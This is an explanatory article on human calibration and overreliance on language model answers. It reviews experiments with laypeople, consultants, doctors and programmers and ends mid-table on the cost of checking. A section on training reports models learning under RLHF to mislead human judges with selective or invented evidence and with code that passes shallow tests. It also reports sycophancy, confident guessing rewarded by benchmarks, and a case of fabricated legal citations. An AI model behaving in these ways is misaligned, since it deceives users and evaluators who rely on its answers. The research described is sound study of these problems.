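When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. The probability of the chosen option contains some information about whether the answer is right, and researchers use it as a measure of the model's confidence. Chatbot users don't normally see this number. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information people get from the model's text.

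In the first experiment, 122 Americans read questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

Steyvers and colleagues scored the estimates by grouping answers according to how confident people were in them, then comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If people are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% of those are right, the group is off by 30 points. The calibration error is the average of these differences across all groups, weighted by group size. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and that of the model's own confidence. People's error was larger for all three models, and on the multiple-choice questions this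 was mainly because they overestimated the model's accuracy.

The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants may have been used to more accurate answers.

That matters less for what they call the discrimination gap, which concerns telling right answers from wrong ones. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would score 50%. So the explanations passed on little of the information in the probabilities.

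A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest answers, about nine words, gave no reasons. Across the three models, people trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling which answers were right. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

The experiment also varied how certain the model sounded, and people trusted an answer less if it began "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the answers whose wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. But people's own answers didn't improve, probably because they knew when to doubt the model but had no better answer of their own. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on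 39% of those questions.

All three models are now old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, so people may overestimate them less. The effect of length is more likely to last, because it depends on how people read.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, looked at what happens when an answer comes with reasons or links. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta that was right half the time. Some answers included an explanation, some had three clickable sources, and some had both or neither. These are the percentages of participants who gave the same answer as Theta:

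| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | 78 |
| An explanation | 78 | 83 |
| Sources | 73 | 68 |
| Both | 80 | 77 |

People agreed more with unexplained wrong answers than with unexplained right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the table is best read down each column. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 and for wrong ones at 5.51. Explanations also made participants less curious. When Theta was wrong, 65% said they would probably ask a follow-up question after an unexplained answer, but only 28% after an explained one, although a follow-up might have exposed the mistake.

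Participants agreed less with wrong answers when sources were provided, even though 189 of the 308 never opened one. Some who did found that the sources contradicted Theta.

Wrong explanations can also contain contradictions that reveal the error, as three of the 12 did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Agreement was 70% for the contradictory explanations and 83% for the consistent ones. This is evidence that an explanation can help people catch an error, but it rests on only three questions, and most people still agreed despite the contradictions.

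In this experiment, an explanation made people 11 points more likely to answer correctly when Theta was right and 4.6 points less likely when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations raise average accuracy for any model that is right more than about 30% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would raise the user's accuracy by about 9 points, but the user would catch even fewer of the model's errors.

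A smaller study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), similarly found that a model's explanations helped people judge whether claims were true, except when the explanations were convincingly wrong. People were generally more than 60% confident in their wrong judgements.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) paired wrong answers with explanations written to persuade. More than 200 participants trusted these answers almost as much as right answers with ordinary explanations. The explanations that worked best looked like expert writing, with authoritative evidence and a neutral tone. The study concerned attackers who tamper with explanations, but accidental errors can come in the same style.

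### Why a missing "I'm not sure" matters

Most answers in ordinary use contain no expression of confidence or doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in 49 different wordings. When the prompt only asked the question, about 5% of answers contained such an expression. When the prompt also asked for one, answers sounded sure more often than unsure. Of the answers that sounded sure, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of those that sounded unsure, so the wording did carry some information.

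Readers treat an answer that expresses no doubt as a confident one. In a follow-up experiment, 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those that claimed certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

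*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more expressions of doubt would help. In the study, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but", and a third group saw answers that expressed no doubt.

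When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers with no doubt expressed were correct 33% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the AI. When the AI was right, it raised accuracy from 78% to 89%. If those rates held generally, the AI would have to be right about 75% of the time before it improved people's accuracy overall.

First-person expressions of doubt raised people's overall accuracy from 64% to 73%, close to the 74% scored by people who had no AI. Impersonal wording had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. The researchers added the doubts at random, regardless of whether the answers were right, so the doubts seem to have worked by making people more careful. They might help more if they appeared mainly on answers that were likely to be wrong.

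People who saw first-person doubts also rated their willingness to use the system again lower, at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. This gives companies a commercial reason to leave doubts out, though the experiment doesn't show that any company acts on it.

Newer models may express doubt more often than the 2023 models. In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues still described confident, fluent output as a common default, but the studies they cited for this were from 2023 and 2024. The experiments with readers are less dated, because a plain statement looks the same whichever model produced it.

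### How training rewards convincing errors

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Both stages contribute to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that pretraining would cause errors even if the text contained none. They compare writing a true statement with the easier job of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Suppose half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and a model sorts them using the probabilities it assigns. Its own rate of errors when it writes then has a lower limit:

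error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but nothing about a person's name reveals their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate relies on the model's probabilities being well calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues argue is the case after pretraining. It also relies on wrong answers far outnumbering right ones, and each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

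Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage it. They usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Imagine two models that both know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One leaves the other 30 blank and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six more right and scores 76, but makes 24 false statements. A developer who chooses by score will pick the model that guesses. If the benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, that model would score 52.

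A bluff also tends to be specific. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, without web search, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct, but an exact date sounds more like knowledge.

Human judgement shapes language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they think is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people can't see an error, this process can reward the answer that contains it.

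*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this by comparing the same models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 experienced readers saw the model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

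RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed people's simple tests even when partly wrong.

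No one had told the models to mislead people, but parts of the design made it easier for them to do so. The passages were about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which most people need about 15 minutes to read. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, so training did not penalize errors that those tests missed. Both models were small, and the effect in current products could be much larger or smaller. Still, many people spend less than three minutes on a chatbot's summary of a long document.

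Zhou and colleagues also traced the shortage of doubt to RLHF. They tested a public reward model on answers to questions about capital cities. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, answers that claimed certainty 0.82 and answers that expressed doubt −1.86. In the human choices used to train it, expressions of doubt were only slightly less common in preferred answers (4.5%) than in rejected ones (5.0%), and people didn't favour claims of certainty either. Training may have turned a mild dislike of hedging into a strong penalty, although the low scores may also reflect that hedging is out of place in answers about capital cities.

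Preferences like these can also teach a model to agree with its user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces it to people's preference for answers that agree with them. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to confirm that their lease allows them to leave early. If the chatbot agrees with 95% of tenants who are right and 80% of those who are wrong, its agreement is only weak evidence for the tenant's reading, favouring it by about 1.2 to 1. The tenant may still mistake the answer for an independent opinion, though it mostly repeats their own.

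### Accepting an answer without weighing it

Checking takes effort, which seems unnecessary when you already have an answer. In the medical experiment, people without the AI did their own internet search for about 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who had the AI's answers with no doubts expressed.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool a specific job but stays in charge of the problem, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

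The experiments used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot if they wished. The chatbot gave the right answer to some questions and confidently gave the tempting wrong answer to others.

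People working alone got 46% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

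In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave offered some people money for right answers and told them after each question whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in a group without money or feedback. But they got only 46% of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% on a question they had to answer alone.

"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behavior. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right 90% of the time, and knows they often fall for trick questions themselves, has a good reason to follow it. The results also don't show whether people accepted an answer without thinking or thought about it and found it convincing. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that already felt right, and people might have rejected less intuitive ones more often.

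*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice said "I don't know" less often, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The questions were designed so that the AI was almost always wrong, and people might respond differently to a more reliable one. If they respond the same way, benchmarks that discourage models from admitting ignorance may indirectly discourage users from admitting it too.

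### Good explanations, wrong applications

Teachers test understanding by asking students to define a concept, because a person who can define it can usually apply it too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the same holds for seven models, including GPT-4o, on 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise examples of each concept, produce new ones and edit existing ones. Error rates were high for every model and subject area, even though the researchers counted errors only where the model had defined the concept correctly.

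Potemkin understanding is named after the Potemkin village, a false front with nothing behind it. The errors are another example of the knowing-doing gap, which readers are likely to miss if they expect a model's abilities to follow human patterns. Stronger models may have narrowed the gap since, as they have at tic-tac-toe.

A game exposes this gap because the model has to act on its own explanation immediately. The blog AI Weirdness describes several games of tic-tac-toe that ChatGPT lost while explaining at length why its moves were good. In one reply, it recommended a corner and then drew its mark in the centre. In another, it said X could not win, below a diagram in which X needed one more square to complete the middle row.

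Some of its advice was wrong in a way that is much harder to spot. The blogger asked how O should reply when X opens in the bottom centre, and ChatGPT recommended any available corner. The two bottom corners are fine, but the top ones lose. Suppose O takes the top left. X takes the bottom left, which forces O to block in the bottom right. X then takes the centre, which also blocks O's diagonal:

```
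  O |   |
 ---+---+---
    | X |
 ---+---+---
  X | X | O
```

X now has a fork and can win in either the top centre or the top right. The advice about corners sounds sensible, and most people would accept it if they only read it, but playing it out for five moves shows that it is wrong.

An essay seldom includes such a test. If someone asks why a company failed or how a tax rule works, the answer is usually just an explanation, which the model doesn't have to apply.

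## How well users of deployed systems judge the answers they get

Someone who gets a memo or advice from a language model has to decide whether to use it, usually without a test as quick as playing out five moves. Measuring how well people decide requires counting both how many of the wrong answers they accept and how many of the right answers they reject.

### What to count

Suppose a model gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the user deals with them like this:

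| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 76 | 14 |
| Rejected | 4 | 6 |

The user accepts 14 of the 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 70%, and rejects 4 of the 80 right ones, an underreliance rate of 5%. If a sound decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, the user makes 82 sound decisions, compared with 80 for someone who accepts every answer without reading it.

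The user has some skill, though two extra sound decisions may not seem worth the effort of reading the answers. Rejecting ten answers at random would throw out about eight right ones and two wrong ones, leaving 74 sound decisions. A user who rejected ten wrong answers would make 90 sound decisions, and one who rejected ten right answers would make 70. All of these users accept 90 answers in 100, so their acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well they judge.

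A survey question about trust is even less informative. A user who correctly thinks the model is right 80% of the time has perfectly calibrated trust, but if they accept every answer, including all the wrong ones, their overreliance rate is 100%. Because the question is about the average answer, it doesn't measure whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones. People usually overrely without meaning to. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts a model's code with a security hole in it, despite knowing enough to have acted differently.

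Carvalho and colleagues advise users to become "more critical", but this can lead to fewer sound decisions. Starting from the same counts, suppose this user reads about a lost game and begins rejecting one in ten of the answers they would have accepted before, without getting any better at choosing which. On average, they now reject 1.4 more wrong answers but also 7.6 more right ones. Overreliance falls from 70% to 63%, underreliance rises from 5% to 14.5%, and sound decisions drop from 82 to about 76. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true for a drug dose but is hardly likely to be for a birthday message.

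Real decisions don't always fit this table. People accept half an answer, or reject a wrong one and replace it with something equally wrong. They may also agree with a model because they would have given the same answer without it, so the better studies record what people thought before they saw the advice. Filling in the table also requires knowing which answers were wrong. Researchers usually know because they chose the cases or planted the errors, which makes the situation less like ordinary use.

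### Laypeople deciding whether to see a doctor

Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, recorded people's decisions before and after they saw a chatbot's advice. They ran the trial online in March 2024 with people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions of symptoms, which real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency treatment, an ordinary doctor and treating the problem at home. Then 299 participants read ChatGPT's advice on the case, 301 others read the result from Ada, an app for assessing symptoms, and both groups chose again.

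ChatGPT's advice barely changed the share of correct choices (54.8% before, 54.2% after), while Ada's raised it from 53.2% to 64.5%. The difference came mainly from cases that people could safely have treated at home, where correct choices rose from 13% to 37% with Ada and fell from 16% to 8% with ChatGPT. Of the 50 people who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose a more urgent option. This may have helped in emergencies, where correct choices rose from 68% to 91%, but there were too few emergencies to rule out chance.

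The main measure of overreliance comes from the 36 people who had chosen correctly and then read wrong advice from ChatGPT. Of these, 22 kept their choice and 14 (39%) gave it up. For underreliance, the paper gives the share of people who started out wrong and corrected themselves after good advice as 57%, but also as 38 out of 52, which is 73%. Neither figure fits the other totals. Only 50 people changed their choice, and the number of correct choices fell by about two, so at most 24 people can have moved from a wrong choice to the right one.

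The researchers in the trial typed each description into ChatGPT with a standard request for advice, and participants read the replies without questioning ChatGPT themselves. Someone with a real rash has to decide which details to mention, and a poor description can lead a good model to a wrong answer. That person would also care more about the result than participants earning about half a euro for a four-minute survey.

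Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used one of the tools themselves. When the advice conflicted with their own view, some resolved the conflict by choosing more urgent care. One had been fairly sure that a problem could wait, but became less sure when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Such reactions might explain why the advice in the trial pushed people towards more urgent care. These people neither believed the advice nor dismissed it, so sorting responses into acceptance and rejection would miss this kind of error.

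### Consultants with a case built to fool the model

Experts might be better at spotting bad advice in their own field. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The article is recent, but the model was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 small tasks, which the researchers had pretested to make sure GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and finished 12% more of the tasks, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), those who had scored in the lower half on a warm-up task improved by 31% and those in the upper half by 11%. A consultant who refused to use GPT-4 for these tasks,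 perhaps because it was bad at games, would have missed large gains in speed and quality.

The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers built this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 plus a short course on how to prompt it, 60%. (The abstract describes the average drop as 19%, but it is 19 percentage points.)

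The course may have done harm, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Consultants who took the course also spent the least time on the case, perhaps because it taught them to get a presentable answer quickly. They averaged 26 minutes, compared with 31 for those who had GPT-4 but not the course and 38 for those without AI.

Graders who didn't know the right brand scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 on coherence and persuasiveness. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged about 6.0. By the published estimates, wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 would average roughly 7. The baseline is rough, because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong, but a partner at the firm who judged these memos by their reasoning alone would probably have preferred the wrong ones. This makes the consultant's mistake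 harder for the next reader to catch.

The Harvard Business School study attributes the consultants' worse results with AI to over-reliance rather than ignorance of the task. Of those who worked without AI, 84.5% solved the case, which supports this explanation because it shows that consultants could do the work. But the size of the drop doesn't show how often AI misleads consultants, because the researchers chose a case on which they knew it would fail. A current model might well find the clue in the interviews.

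### Doctors with planted errors

The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

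Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations got the top diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors who saw the altered set, which had errors in three of its six cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, it would have been right in only about 62% of the cases with errors. On that assumption, the planted errors raised the rate of wrong diagnoses from about 10% to 38%.

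These are the rates at which people in the trials ended up wrong after bad advice:

| Who | Model | Wrong after bad advice | Wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople who had first chosen correctly | ChatGPT | 39% | not reported |
| Consultants | GPT-4 | 29% | 16% (no AI) |
| Consultants who took the prompting course | GPT-4 | 40% | 16% (no AI) |
| Doctors | ChatGPT-4o | about 38% | about 10% (unaltered advice) |

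The comparison is loose, because some consultants may have got a right answer from GPT-4, and some doctors may never have opened the bad recommendations. Still, all of these rates are well below those in quiz experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Jones and colleagues, where people without feedback followed wrong answers 80% to 89% of the time. The people in the table most likely did better because they could check the advice against a first opinion, the interview notes, their medical training or something similar, though a sizable minority still followed wrong advice.

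Even doctors who sense a problem with a model's answer may fail to correct for it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from the model, although the doctors tended to rate such responses poorly. Letting them read the model's reasoning on a further attempt didn't reduce the effect. The 95% interval for the main odds ratio runs from about 6 to almost 5,900, so the study shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

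*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a remedy with ChatGPT-5.1. In it, 72 doctors worked through six cases, and three of ChatGPT's recommendations again contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each case that the researchers derived from three different language models. The1 second group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

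The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Only the traffic light could help doctors identify which three recommendations to doubt. The benchmark figure was the same for all six cases, so it could only make them more careful in general. Similarly, news that a model lost at tic-tac-toe could make users more careful, but it couldn't help them identify which answers to doubt.

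Doctors can also benefit less than they should from a good model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial involved 50 doctors and that the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

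Some of that gap is probably underreliance, but the doctors may also never have seen answers as good as the ones behind the model's high score. A doctor who asks only whether a symptom fits one disease won't get the full diagnosis that the model could have given. A researcher would have to compare each doctor's final answer with the model's replies to that doctor to separate the two explanations.

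### Programmers on their own projects

The consultants and doctors worked on prepared cases. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real use by studying 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models of the time.

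Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time per job by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20%. It had actually increased the time by 19%, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The programmers were selective about the model's code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up what it wrote. Other developers usually reviewed the finished work, and these projects have strict standards. The programmers probably seldom relied too much on individual answers, though nobody counted how often they did. But they misjudged whether using the tool was worth the time.

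The developers had a fair idea of which jobs would be long and which short, as their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. The time lost to using AI was spread over many small delays. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it, in addition to the time they spent writing prompts. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the jobs feel quicker, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explains the slowdown.

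METR (2025), the independent AI evaluator that ran the trial, thought that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust conclusion than the slowdown itself. That seems right, because the slowdown depended on conditions that many programmers don't share, above all that participants worked on huge projects they already knew very well.

The first trial's result is also out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) gave 57 programmers more than 800 tasks to do with or without AI. AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial and by an estimated 4% for the 47 newcomers. Both margins of error run from a substantial saving to a 9% slowdown.

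METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back jobs they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the jobs for which AI was forbidden. METR concludes that the true saving is probably larger than the estimates, since the missing jobs are those on which people expected AI to help most. This is plausible, and models had clearly improved. But the conclusion depends partly on programmers' expectations about AI, and the first trial is strong evidence that such expectations can be badly wrong.

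### What users report about themselves

Surveys can cover months of real use, but the researchers never see the answers the models gave. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, academics and other technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent claimed to be three times as fast. The median for the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

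METR expected a gap of this kind because AI leads people to take on tasks that are now quick but were never very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for some data. Someone can truthfully report that the dashboard took an hour instead of two days and still have gained little from it.

There are also reasons to doubt the value figures. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when it was slowing down the programmers in the first trial. Both results could be true, since different people were answering a different question, but the comparison makes the estimates less credible.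 Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

Surveys of the wider workforce more often ask about checking. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. This figure is a share of people, so it doesn't show how often they skip the check or what happens when they do. Some of those unchecked answers were right, and using them was a sound decision. In the invented example, a user who never checks makes only two fewer sound decisions in 100 than one who checks.

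More worryingly, over half of the employees in the same study said they had made mistakes at work by relying too much on AI. These people had found out that an answer was wrong, so their reports come closer to measuring overreliance, though they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025, using largely open questions about ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always checked the answers, 51% sometimes and 11% never. They cite another survey, by the consulting firm EY, which found that only 27% of users in Germany regularly verified AI output. Differences between the samples may explain the gap, because Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and a quarter of their respondents were students. People also like to describe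 themselves as careful. Some who claimed to check everything admitted elsewhere in the survey that they used the model's summaries uncritically. Perhaps they think of a summary as a shorter version of the original text and don't consider that its claims could be false.

About half of the users (49%) said that hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a large one. Some of the large losses seem to have happened during the survey, when people saw an example of a hallucination. One user wrote that it made every earlier answer feel insecure, and another, who had relied on ChatGPT for many summaries, wondered about giving it up. Seeing a model fail strikingly at a game might produce similar reactions, at least briefly.

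A quarter of the users said they checked more when a mistake would matter more, which is sensible. Others waited for a sign of trouble, including one who checked only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Among people who had noticed hallucinations, 58% recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Relying on such signs catches obvious errors but misses fluent ones. Users can't report errors they missed, so the roughly one in seven who said they weren't sure whether they had ever met a hallucination may have given the most accurate answer.

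Programmers can distrust AI tools and still use them heavily. The blogger Dubach cites Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, in which 46% didn't trust the output of AI tools. The title of Dubach's post puts the share of developers who use such tools at 93%. A programmer who distrusts a suggestion can run it and see whether it works, and the programmers in METR's first trial threw most suggestions away. Someone who asks a chatbot about their pension can't test the answer that way, so the same level of distrust would help them much less.

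### Errors that come to light

Ibrahim and colleagues describe a US case in which lawyers filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had invented. The lawyers hadn't checked the citations, although they were trained to. The error surfaced because people who read court filings have a strong interest in looking up the cases. Few other documents have such readers, so six invented studies in an internal marketing report might go unnoticed.

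Ibrahim and colleagues also reviewed 1,339 reports from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. They asked three language models whether each incident involved people relying on an AI system of any kind without adequate checking, and counted an incident only if all three agreed that it did. One of the researchers validated the ratings by hand. The number of such incidents grew as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of reported incidents over the decade.

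Counts like these prove that overreliance happens, including among professionals, but they can't show how common it is. A hundred briefs with invented citations could come from one careless lawyer in ten or one in ten thousand, depending on how many lawyers use AI and how many judges check citations. If the count doubles in a year, lawyers may have become more careless, more of them may be using AI, or courts may have started checking. Underreliance leaves no record, because nobody reports a good answer that a lawyer declined to use.

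Companies that run AI products have far better records of what people do. Cursor, for example, logs how many lines of code it suggests and how many the programmer accepts, and researchers collected those logs in METR's first trial. But as noted earlier, an acceptance rate doesn't show whether people accepted the right suggestions. Suppose 60 of 100 suggestions were good and a programmer accepted 44. They may have accepted 44 good ones and no bad ones, or all 40 bad ones and only 4 good ones, and the acceptance rate would be the same. Records of whether people click on cited sources have a similar problem. Most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source, but some may have already known the answer.

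Few studies include both observations of ordinary users and a record of which answers were wrong. Vignette trials include only the record, while surveys and logs include only the observations. A company could collect both by sampling real conversations with users' permission, paying experts to mark the answers, and asking the users what they did with those answers.

Measuring overreliance this way would be expensive, and more so as models improve, because overreliance shows up only on wrong answers. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, experts have to mark about 2,000 answers to find 100 errors, which is only enough to measure an overreliance rate of 70% to within about 9 percentage points. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, they have to mark about 10,000 answers to find as many errors.

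The same arithmetic applies to a direct test of whether seeing a model lose simple games makes people better users. Researchers would show half of a large group a model losing at tic-tac-toe, then compare the two halves' decisions in their ordinary work over some weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 70% to 60%, they would need about 350 wrong answers in each half. If the model errs 5% of the time, they would have to mark about 7,000 answers per half. They would also have to count the right answers that each half rejected, since seeing the model lose could lower overreliance just by making people suspicious of every answer.

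## Deciding which answers to check and how many

Gary Smith, the economist who asked chatbots about a rotated tic-tac-toe board, concluded from their replies that people who know the answer don't need to ask a language model and people who don't know it can't trust the model. In *AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees that this is literally true but says the models can still be useful, because expert users often don't know the answer but can test a possible one by running code or looking something up.

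Testing an answer is often much easier than producing it. Someone who can't solve the bat-and-ball puzzle can still add 5 cents to $1.05 and get $1.10. In a harder case, described by a reader in the comments under Gelman's post, DeepSeek used the wrong shortcut formula to value two streams of income. The reader had to argue with it at length, partly because the reader's own formula had a misplaced parenthesis. Once they agreed, DeepSeek confirmed the result by working out the value year by year. Anyone who understands discounting could do that calculation in a spreadsheet without knowing either formula, though the reader concluded that people will need to know more than the model to be safe from such errors.

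Gelman's reply works less well for other tasks. For example, a user has to read the original to find out whether a summary omits an important condition, which is what they hoped to avoid. Whether to check therefore depends on how much work checking takes as well as on how much the user trusts the model.

### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth making when:

chance of error × loss from an uncaught error × chance that the check finds it > cost of checking

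Suppose a small firm uses a model to work out price quotes. A wrong quote costs the firm $400 on average. Checking a quote takes $5 of somebody's time and catches 80% of errors, so checking a wrong quote saves $320 on average. A check pays for itself if the chance of error is above 5 ÷ 320, or about 1.6%. If 5% of quotes are wrong, checking 100 of them costs $500 and prevents $1,600 in losses. If only 0.5% are wrong, the same $500 prevents $160.

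The break-even rate varies enormously between tasks. All the figures here are invented:

| Task | Loss from an uncaught error | Errors the check finds | Cost of a check | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming newsletter names | $0.50 | 80% | $1 | None |
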